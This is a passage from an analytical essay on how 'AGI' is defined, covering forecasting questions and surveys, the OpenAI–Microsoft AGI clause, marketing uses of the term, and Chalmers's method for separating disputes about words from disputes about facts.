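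Their argument from limited resources is more persuasive. With the same resources, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that has to do many, as AlphaFold did with proteins. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, because the two compete for the same parameters. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. Yet they acknowledge that training on one task can improve performance on another when the two share a common structure, and that a broad system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts of its own. A team of specialists would be one such system, and Byrnes's AI, with its downloaded AlphaFold, would be another. The advantage of specialists is therefore a good reason for a general system to use them, but it doesn't show that general systems are impossible.

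### Learning under another name?

The proposed replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that are beyond them. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

This is the learning criterion with a few changes, and they say their definition is closest to Chollet's, though they object to his calling it general and to his using human intelligence as the benchmark. They also set a far higher standard than Voss, whose project aimed for roughly the level of an animal. Speed also differs from skill-acquisition efficiency. Suppose one system needs 10,000 marked drawings to learn a building code but gets through them in an hour, while another needs only 20 but takes a day. The second system is slower but probably more efficient in Chollet's sense. Elsewhere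 in the paper they mention speed and efficiency together, so they may want both.

The new name does not remove the old difficulties. The extra tasks have to be useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define "useful". They claim that definitions based on learning have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation, whereas those based on performance need an endless list of tests. But measuring that speed still requires choosing which tasks to time, because a system that learns languages in a day might take a year to learn plumbing.

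SAI is also at least as broad as the AGI it is meant to replace. The paper quotes Hassabis describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A single system with SAI would either meet that description already or be able to learn what it lacked. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer many specialised systems to one, but their definition doesn't require that. LeCun rejects AGI as a concept, but the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to surpass human intelligence eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

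Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that they are arguing about semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. Researchers who believe that humans are the model of generality may try to copy them and neglect valuable things that people can't do. This is a fair criticism of the Turing test and, to a lesser extent, of Hendrycks and colleagues' list. It doesn't apply to anyone who already uses "general" to mean a wide capacity to learn.

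### More general than a chimpanzee

Another way to avoid the confusion is to keep the word "general" but treat it as a comparison. Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests reading "general intelligence" as short for "Significantly More Generally Applicable Intelligence", where the comparison is with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people learn an enormous variety of things for which evolution gave them no instinct. Byrnes lists some of the results, including living on every continent, walking on the moon and inventing computers.

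On this reading, LeCun can be right that people are poor at chess compared with a computer but wrong that their intelligence isn't general, because people can learn chess, contract law and carpentry, and a chimpanzee can't learn any of them. The comparison also allows for machines that are more general than people, as Richards did, and for machines that can learn nearly anything but never become very good at it. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much more general counts as "significantly", and comparing two systems still requires some way of counting tasks. Any reasonable count would rank people above chimpanzees, but the choice of method could matter a lot when comparing a machine that had learned forty trades with one that had learned four hundred board games.

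The no free lunch theorem implies that no person, machine or team can match the best specialist on every conceivable problem, so no intelligence is general in the universal sense. The theorem still allows a system to do, or learn to do, a very wide range of the tasks that arise in a world as regular as ours, and one system to be much more general than another. The engineer wanted to know whether the house system could learn another line of work. Unlike the rulings of a permit office that tosses coins, the work people do has patterns that a learner can find.

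## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and contracts

Forecasters and contract lawyers need a settled definition of "general AI" so that people can later judge whether it has arrived. In October 2026 Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the yearly *State of AI Report*, ended a list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticizes this omission and asks how anyone will mark the prediction a year later. Benaich marks his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The prediction was safe from the start if he uses Chen and colleagues' definition, since they think AGI already exists, but it is much riskier if he means a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

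### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, is much more explicit. It has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, in January 2020. An older version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, called such a system "an artificial general intelligence", so a machine that would have been AGI under the old title is only weakly general under the new one. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, gives the conditions for the harder question in its copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

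In each question, a single system has to meet four conditions. The last column of the table gives the criterion that each condition fits best.

| Question | Condition | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Conversation |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Range |
| Weakly general | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Range |
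| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Learning |
| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound | Conversation |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Range |
| General | Answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large exam set, and 90% on average | Range |
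| General | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Range |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the sofa, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the door. Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, developed the exam set before that paper. The exam set's minimum of 75% in every subject is a safeguard that his later scale lacks.

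Of Metaculus's two questions, only the easier one, on "weakly general" AI, has a condition about learning. Its SAT condition also limits preparation. A system could meet all four conditions for "general" AI with skills it acquired before its release. Assembling the model car might require learning if the system had never seen the kit, but nothing prevents its makers from having it practice the assembly beforehand. A participant in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still count. Someone who defines general AI by the ability to learn would share that worry, and would probably find the weakly general system more interesting.

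Both questions also require the system to be "unified", which means it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning about an exam question or name the objects it sees while it plays or builds. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, so the fixed set of house-designing components would fail. The growing set might pass if its coordinator could give such explanations, though Drexler would call it general either way.

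Because one system has to meet every condition, the forecast depends heavily on the slowest. Suppose a system had an 80% chance of meeting each of the four by the end of 2027, and that the chances were independent. The chance of its meeting all four would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

so a forecaster who thought every single condition likely would still bet against the whole. In reality the chances are not independent, since a system that can do one of these things is more likely to manage the others, and the true figure would lie somewhere between 41% and 80%. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast for the weakly general system was 18 October 2025.

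The questions can close without anybody running the tests, even though the conditions look strict. A confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions is enough. If the easier question is disputed, its author and two experts he chooses vote on it. For the harder question, such a vote can settle the matter by itself.

### What the dates measure

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For the easier question, they also gave about a one in four chance to a date of 23 September 2026 or earlier, which had already passed. A past date was still possible because the official date is the day developers publicly describe a system that people later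 judge to qualify. Some of the uncertainty was therefore about how to classify the systems of 2026.

The two questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, who probably overlap a good deal, so the gap of three years and two months comes mainly from the difference in conditions. The gap was more than five and a half years in October 2025, when the medians were October 2027 and June 2033. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 and February 2033, a little over four and a half years apart, and in July they were August 2028 and October 2032. Between June and late October the median for the general system became more than two years earlier. Its conditions did not change in that time, so forecasters must have changed their minds about AI, or different forecasters must have joined.

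The gap between forecasts for the two definitions should shrink if forecasters come to expect faster progress. If the harder definition requires 12 more units of progress than the easier one, and AI advances by 2 units a year, the definitions are 12 ÷ 2 = 6 years apart. At 4 units a year, they are only 3 years apart. The gap in years therefore depends on the expected rate of progress, and the choice of definition matters more to people who expect slow progress.

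Other groups give much later dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It also had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

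The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, gave 2050 as the median year. The superforecasters' year was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it takes longer, which the Metaculus dates do not. A forecaster who held exactly the experts' median views would give AGI only a

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

chance of arriving by 2050. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, so by a rough interpolation the overall chance would reach 50% at around 2057.

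AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed academic AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the group's December 2024 survey, which had 1,580 respondents and was published in September 2026. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. The median for the same question was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. This definition is among the most demanding of those based on range of tasks, though it allows different machines to do different tasks.

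| Forecast | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general system | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general system | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

### Definitions or beliefs?

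The Metaculus forecast for a general system and the experts' forecast for AGI are about twenty years apart. The difference in definitions could explain the whole gap. A system might build the model car and pass the exams but still do worse than good professionals at half of their work, and a forecaster who expected slow progress would then predict AGI many years later. The figures do not confirm this explanation, because the two groups answered different questions.

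The eight-year gap between AI Impacts and the experts is easier to interpret, because AI Impacts respondents gave the earlier date even though their definition should have led to a later one. Doing *every* task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people is harder in most respects than doing 90% of non-physical tasks at up to five times the cost. AI Impacts also asked its question more than a year earlier, when forecasts were generally later. The experts' question also required that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree, but these requirements would have to add well over eight years to explain the gap. More probably, at least eight years come from differences in who answered and how the question was put.

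The two groups of respondents differ. Metaculus forecasters choose the questions that interest them. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less in such venues.

Groups make different forecasts even when they answer the same precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives evidence that beliefs about the speed of AI progress are often badly wrong. His own error didn't come from an unclear definition.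 He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

A looser definition allows even more disagreement. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought nobody could build it. The sample is small, and the respondents may have agreed about what current systems do but disagreed about what counts as a "wide range".

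The last row of the table shows the oddest result. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 2098, which is 56 years later. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the 2023 round, between 2047 and 2116, by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation does not fit the wording of the questions, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. AI Impacts is not sure what causes the difference. Perhaps "every task" sounds like a technical milestone, while "every occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges. If so, the associations of a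 phrase can shift a forecast by decades, even when the definitions hardly differ.

Researchers could separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the respondents by asking both groups both questions in the same month. Metaculus forecasters would estimate a date for the experts' AGI, and the experts would estimate one for the Metaculus conditions. If the forecasters gave 2047 for the experts' AGI and the experts gave 2033 for the Metaculus conditions, most of the twenty-year gap would come from the definitions. If those dates were swapped, most of it would come from the people. The forecasters might also put four years between the two definitions where the experts put fifteen, which would suggest that the groups disagree about the speed of progress. Each person should answer both questions, so that researchers could ask anyone who put every occupation decades after every task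 to explain why.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft, its largest investor, had a licence that covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had been reached. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", left the board a lot of discretion. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more exact definition in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI once it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

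The profit threshold appealed to lawyers because accountants can count profits and Microsoft would not lose access to the technology before it had a chance to earn its return. But the threshold does not test for human-like conversation, a wide range of tasks or the ability to learn new ones. A program that only picked shares might earn $100 billion without being able to hold a conversation, do a second job or learn one. It is also possible that a system able to learn any trade in a week might earn nothing because a competitor gave away an equally good one.

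Profit is an even worse test than the economic value in OpenAI's charter, because it also depends on prices and costs. A system that brings in $180 billion and costs $70 billion to run makes a profit of $110 billion and passes. If more expensive electricity and chips raise the cost to $90 billion, profit falls to $90 billion and the same system fails. The reported wording, systems that *can* generate the profits, might avoid this by counting money a system could earn but doesn't. But someone would then have to estimate that amount, and the contract would no longer rest on a figure that accountants can check.

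On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. The announcement did not include the names of the panel's members or the definition they would use.

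Such a panel would have had to choose between the client's criterion and the engineer's. Experts who judged a model by the range of tasks it could do might have approved one that experts who judged by the ability to learn new tasks would have rejected, and the losing company would have had good arguments for an appeal. If OpenAI paid Microsoft a fifth of, say, $50 billion in yearly revenue, each year without a verdict would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

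In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology made, so they no longer depended on deciding what AGI was.

### AGI as a marketing term

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht are among the critics who regard AGI as a marketing term. They can find plenty of evidence in the term's history since 2018. Companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and without an agreed criterion, a company can choose the one its latest product comes closest to meeting. According to a Greek article on Insider.gr based on Bloomberg's reporting, when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era. Such a hint attracts attention but commits the company to very little, because no test result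 could prove it wrong.

Critics are right that companies often use "AGI" as a marketing term, but this does not show that the term has no other use. Some diets are healthier than others, even though food companies print "healthy" on boxes of sugary cereal. Using the label could also carry legal risk. While Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology ended at AGI, a declaration by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI could have started a legal fight with Microsoft, its largest investor.

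Defenders of the term reply that a vague goal can still guide research. Doctors have cured many people without agreeing on an exact definition of health. The researchers who met in 2006 had no agreed definition of AGI, but the name still distinguished their work from work on special-purpose systems. Some later attempts to define the term produced tools that others could use, including Chollet's puzzles and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores.

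Researchers can leave the definition of AGI open because they can pursue different versions of the goal at once and compare results. An open definition is less helpful to an investor asked to pay for "AGI by 2027", who would do better to ask which tasks the system will do by then, how well, and how much it will cost to teach it a new one.

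## Telling disagreements about words from disagreements about facts

An investor who asks what "AGI by 2027" will be able to do replaces a disputed word with questions that people can answer. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends much the same approach for disputes of every kind, and explains how to tell whether any disagreement remains afterwards.

He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The man does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. The people arguing all know where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so once they separate the two meanings they have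 nothing left to dispute.

For Chalmers, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. It is partly verbal when the parties also disagree about the facts. People can dispute the same sentence in either way. If one person had seen a squirrel and the other a mouse, for example, their dispute over the same words could be factual. So whether a dispute over "Is this general AI?" is verbal depends on who is arguing and what else they believe.

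James supplied two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a method of elimination, which works without definitions:

1. Forbid the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word about which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the sentence instead. If there is none, they were almost certainly arguing about the word.

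Chalmers gives a rough check for whether a sentence is part of the original dispute. For example, "The house system could learn to plan bus timetables within a month" is part of the dispute between the client and the engineer if they would agree that the system is general once both accepted the sentence, and agree that it isn't once both rejected it. Chalmers excludes sentences that would end the dispute only by fixing what the word means. Two people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet might stop once they knew who was president of the astronomical society, if they let the president decide what "planet" means, but they would have learned nothing about Pluto.

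If the replacement sentence contains another disputed word, such as "learn", one forbids that word as well. The method fails for a few words, perhaps including "good", that are so basic that nobody could state the dispute without them. "General AI" is not that basic, because one can compare systems by the hours, files and days they need for a new task without using the term.

Some verbal disputes still matter. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, and words such as "torture" that imply a judgement. When Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was set to end once AGI was reached, the two companies could not dismiss the word as a distraction, because their rights depended on what it meant.

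### Agreeing and disagreeing by accident

Suppose one person believes that general AI arrived in 2023 and another believes that it will never arrive. They give the same answers when asked what AI will be able to do in 2030, which jobs it will have taken over, and how much it will cost to teach it a new one. They disagree only about what "general AI" means, although a survey asking when it will arrive would put them at opposite extremes.

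People also often seem to agree only because they use the same word for different things. Two directors of a company might both sign a plan that assumes "AGI by 2030", when one expects a program that passes every exam but needs a person to supervise it, and the other expects one that does all the staff's work, so that the company can close its offices. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It can do more damage than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree have no reason to ask each other what they mean.

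The hardest case to recognise is a dispute over a label that someone has dismissed as semantics even though the parties expect different things to happen. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses people who have argued carefully of arguing about nothing. Many arguments about AGI are not careful, so the accusation is probably true more often there than in philosophy. But we can ask anyone who makes it to try the method first, which usually takes a few minutes.

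### Whether a society of specialists deserves the name

Blake Richards wondered to what extent an AI organised as a society of specialists would count as AGI, and Byrnes answered with an emphatic yes. Applying the method here means forbidding the words "AGI" and "general" and seeing what each of them would still assert.

Neither side doubts that a collection of AI specialists could be as versatile as a human society. Their disagreement about what to call such a collection is therefore only about words, and they could settle it by choosing a name arbitrarily.

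But Byrnes and Richards still seem to disagree about another sentence: "One system could work out how to build a specialist for folding proteins, another for managing traffic and another for almost any job that people care about." Byrnes finds this easy to believe. Richards doubted that one system would ever do everything on his list, but he meant doing the jobs, not building systems to do them, so the two may disagree less than it appears. Someone would have to ask Richards about Byrnes's sentence to find out.

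The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the society. The factual part is about how widely the ability to develop new specialists would carry over from one field to another, and the choice of name doesn't affect that.

### An AI that has to run a restaurant

A 2025 exchange between Byrnes and a commenter began with a suspicion that they had nothing to argue about. Byrnes had written that today's AI needs a great deal of development work before it can do each new job. Some people who expect language models to become general AI answer that other AI systems will eventually do this work. Byrnes thought that answer didn't go far enough. About eight billion people have more or less the same brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can figure it out. He expects that one design of general AI will be able to do the same, without people or machines doing separate development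 work for each job.

The commenter saw no important difference between an AI that learns a skill and AI systems that do the development work needed to produce it. Either way, the result is a system that can do the job. The process might be a learning method that keeps running while the system works, or training in practice environments built by other AI systems, much as people go to school. The commenter thought it made little difference which process was used "so long as it works quickly and cheaply".

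This looks like a dispute about the word "learn", so it helps to restate it without that word, or "development" and "skill". Byrnes did something similar by asking what would physically happen if an AI had to run a restaurant. He answered that the people he had in mind would describe collecting a giant set of emails and files from people who had run restaurants successfully and training the AI on them, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever done either. Such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

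That is a factual claim, and it passes Chalmers's check fairly well. If both had believed that the data would always be available within a week for very little money, they would have agreed that the distinction was unimportant. Both cared about how fast AI would advance once it reached roughly human ability, and Byrnes conceded that if the work were always about as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning, its precise nature wouldn't matter much to that question.

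The commenter then conceded that the difference was real, but did not expect it to change the answer much. The commenter argued that people would also benefit from preparing their own training material for hard tasks, especially if one person could learn a skill and pass it to thousands of copies. A general AI could probably run a restaurant without the simulation, though it might do better with one. As AI systems became more capable, perhaps beyond the level of general AI, they would be able to match people without such preparation on tasks that people can do without it.

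Copying has a large effect on the cost of these projects. Suppose that collecting the files and building the simulated restaurant costs £2 million and takes eight months. If the trained system then runs 10,000 similar restaurants, the cost is

£2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = £200

for each of them, which is less than a week's wages for a trainee. If the skill is useful in only one place, such as a restaurant on a research ship, that one customer has to pay £2 million and wait eight months. The commenter's position is therefore strongest for jobs that exist in thousands of similar copies, and Byrnes's for jobs that are rare or new, where nobody has any files to collect.

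The commenter had also suggested that any real disagreement might be about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a limited amount of data. Byrnes found the term misleading because people often do things that nobody has done before, for which there are no samples. The commenter replied that one can still compare how well people and AI learn from the same experience, for instance on the job, but accepted that the comparison is meaningless for a task in which people don't use learning.

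By the end, both accepted that the two processes differ and that the difference would not matter if the work were always fast and cheap. They still disagreed about how often it would be fast and cheap, and so about how much the difference would affect the speed of progress. Their dispute was about time, money and the existence of data, although it had looked like one about words, and an experiment could provide evidence on it. Researchers could give AI systems twenty jobs for which no collection of records exists, allow any method of preparation, and compare the time and cost with those of training a person.

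### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's president hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize did not claim that the model was AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

To find where the three parties disagree, one can ask them about a series of claims that don't use the word "AGI". One such claim is that Astra can work out the rules of a short, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person if it keeps a record of its earlier work. ARC Prize's measurements support this, and someone could accept it without conceding anything about AGI, so the parties are unlikely to disagree about it.

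People may well disagree about whether Astra would do equally well at games quite unlike any that its developers had prepared it for, since nobody has published an independent check of how much Astra's performance depended on earlier practice. This disagreement is factual and would be fairly easy to settle.

Nobody has published a test of the claim that Astra could take an office job and improve as much in three months as a new employee would. The claim would also require applying the method a second time, because a defender of Astra might count its saved notes as learning and a critic might not. They can avoid the word "learning" by asking whether Astra does the work better in December because of the corrections it received in October. If it does, they don't need to agree on where it stores the corrections, which is an engineering question.

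OpenAI's charter defines general AI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A hint about an era is not a claim that Astra meets this definition, and none of the game scores would show that it does.

Chalmers recommends using subscripts to distinguish rival definitions. AGI<sub>1</sub> can stand for a system that learns unfamiliar short tasks as efficiently as people, AGI<sub>2</sub> for one that meets the charter's definition, and AGI<sub>3</sub> for one with a perfect score on the list of abilities by Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues. There is a reasonable case that Astra is AGI<sub>1</sub>, no good case yet that it is AGI<sub>2</sub>, and no official score to show whether it is AGI<sub>3</sub>. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to call Astra AGI.

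Some of the facts have changed in the developers' favour since the argument began. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports that in 2023 Marcus held that arithmetical and logical reasoning were necessary for AGI. Two years later, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and deduction under a published definition of AGI that he had co-signed. It still scored zero for lasting memory, and a sceptic who now points to that gap is using a condition from the same definition.

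### Moving the goalposts

Believers in AI progress often complain that when a machine passes a test that was supposed to show intelligence, sceptics say that real intelligence is something else. Some say that people in 2010 would have recognised current language models as AGI, and that the definition changed as soon as such models existed.

The charge is partly historical, so readers can check it against what people wrote. The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on evidence up to October 2026, and some are debatable.

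| Definition or test | What it required | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Pass for a human being in typed conversation | Yes, in short and casual games |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence | Not shown |
| Voss, 2002 | Acquire knowledge and skills autonomously in a wide range of fields | Disputed |
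| Nilsson, 2005 | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | For a fraction of them |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Solve varied complex problems, including ones unknown to its makers, with some self-understanding and autonomy | Arguably |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |

The term "AGI" never had a single standard that people could later change. Someone who adopted Goertzel and Pennachin's loose description can fairly claim that it has been met, or nearly. Someone who adopted Nilsson's standard, or the closely related idea of a machine that can learn any job a person can do, can deny that AGI is here without having changed position. People's memories of how the term was used in 2010 differ in the same way, with some remembering it as a fluent ability to reason about whatever comes up and others remembering the standard about jobs.

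Anyone who makes the charge therefore has to name a person. If someone wrote in 2015 that holding a conversation would prove general intelligence, and now says that it proves nothing, the charge is accurate. But there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind. The person may have expected, as many did, that a machine could converse well only if it could also do most other mental work, and then learned that a machine can converse well without that wider ability. That person should admit that the earlier statement was a mistake.

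It also matters whether a sceptic has replaced a test or a criterion. The puzzles that test Chollet's criterion, for example, are in their third version, but the criterion dates from 2019. It is reasonable to replace a test that people can prepare for, as examiners do when they write new questions each year. But a sceptic who kept doing this indefinitely would hold a view that no evidence could change. Sceptics can best avoid this by stating beforehand what result would change their minds, and whether passing is enough for general AI or only necessary. ARC Prize expects any future AGI to be able to solve its games, which makes success necessary but not always sufficient.

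Doubts about giving machines tests made for people also predate language models. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written by an undergraduate as a project for part of a term, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a series, guessed at the rest, and could do nothing else. Sanghi and Dowe wanted to show that such tests do not measure intelligence in machines. A sceptic who makes this objection to a language model's IQ score today is therefore using an argument that was not invented to discredit language models.

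Enthusiasts can also change the standard for general AI, usually by lowering it. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that AI had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this implied that whatever the models could not do was less important. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not explain why arithmetic and sticking to the facts should matter less than translating or writing programs, which the models did well.

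### Arguing about how the word should be used

Two people who know a racehorse's speed, training and record may still disagree about whether the horse is an athlete. They are arguing about how people *should* use the word, perhaps because an athlete deserves a kind of admiration that a fast animal does not. Neither is mistaken about the horse, and they may not care how most people use the word. They can argue this way without mentioning the word itself, just by saying that the horse is or isn't an athlete. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation, and think many disputes in philosophy are examples of it.

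Much of the argument over AGI fits this description. When Morris and colleagues rejected a definition based on economic value, they were recommending a better use of the term, not reporting how people use it. Such a negotiation can be reasonable or silly, depending on what the parties want the word for. The method of elimination will not resolve it, because the parties disagree about what to do, but it helps show that this is what they are arguing about.

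Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine what is at stake in choosing a definition. They observe that calling behaviour "intelligent" both describes and praises it, as calling it "healthy" does, so anyone who defines such a word has to decide which behaviour deserves the praise. They then go through the decisions behind well-known definitions.

OpenAI's charter emphasizes economic value. A test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar goes further and requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, since physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones, and see it as a preference for mental work. Morris and colleagues may simply have wanted a definition that would apply to systems without bodies, but a nurse or a builder might still ask why the definition should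 be made to suit software.

Another decision is whether to compare a machine with one person or with a group. Most definitions and tests treat intelligence as a property of an individual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellectual capacity of humanity, and firms, academic communities and countries can solve problems that no member could solve alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that AI research might have produced very different systems if it had aimed to match groups. In the case of the house system, someone who thinks of intelligence as belonging to groups would naturally call the growing set of components general. Those who think of it as belonging to individuals would look for a single component that is general.

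Legg and Hutter's formula treats intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals a system is given, but one could also count the ability to judge those goals as part of intelligence. Suppose a client wants her house on a flood plain and the town is careless enough to allow it. The formula would score a system that obtains the permit above one that refuses or argues with her, because only the first achieves its given goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a field that measures only success at given goals will tend to build machines that cannot question those goals.

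Even wanting a definition that everyone can measure has consequences. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress, and drew inspiration from the official levels of automation for cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for assessing risks may not be the best one for tracking progress, and that choosing a scale for risks requires deciding which risks matter most. They add that critics of the car scale say it promotes a single vision of the future of transport while appearing only to describe technology. Once institutions organise their work around a scale, people take it for granted.

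These are good observations, but they need two qualifications. First, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values, which explain at most part of it. The client and the engineer both want a sound house now and a system that will still be useful in five years. They choose different criteria because they disagree about what a permit is evidence of, which is a factual question. Second, even when people choose a criterion because of their values, whether something meets it can still be a matter of fact. If a town limits the height of houses for political reasons, a surveyor can still measure whether a house is too high.

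Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that more people should take part in deciding what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building, particularly those AI is likely to harm. That seems right for choosing goals, which affects everyone. It is less clear that wide participation would improve the definition used in a forecasting question or a contract, where the parties mainly need to know in advance how the answer will be decided.

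### Whether to drop the term

Forbidding the word "AGI" clears up so many disputes that one might forbid it permanently. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors want to replace it, and the critics who regard it as marketing would be glad to see it go. People can agree on the word while meaning different things by it, so an investor and a founder can sign the same document while expecting different futures. The word also carries prestige, which gives companies a reason to stretch it. And it is easy to do without in any particular argument. A company can instead say "This system does 150 of these 200 jobs to a professional standard, and needs about ten hours of human help to start on another", which is longer than "This system is AGI" but which a buyer can check.

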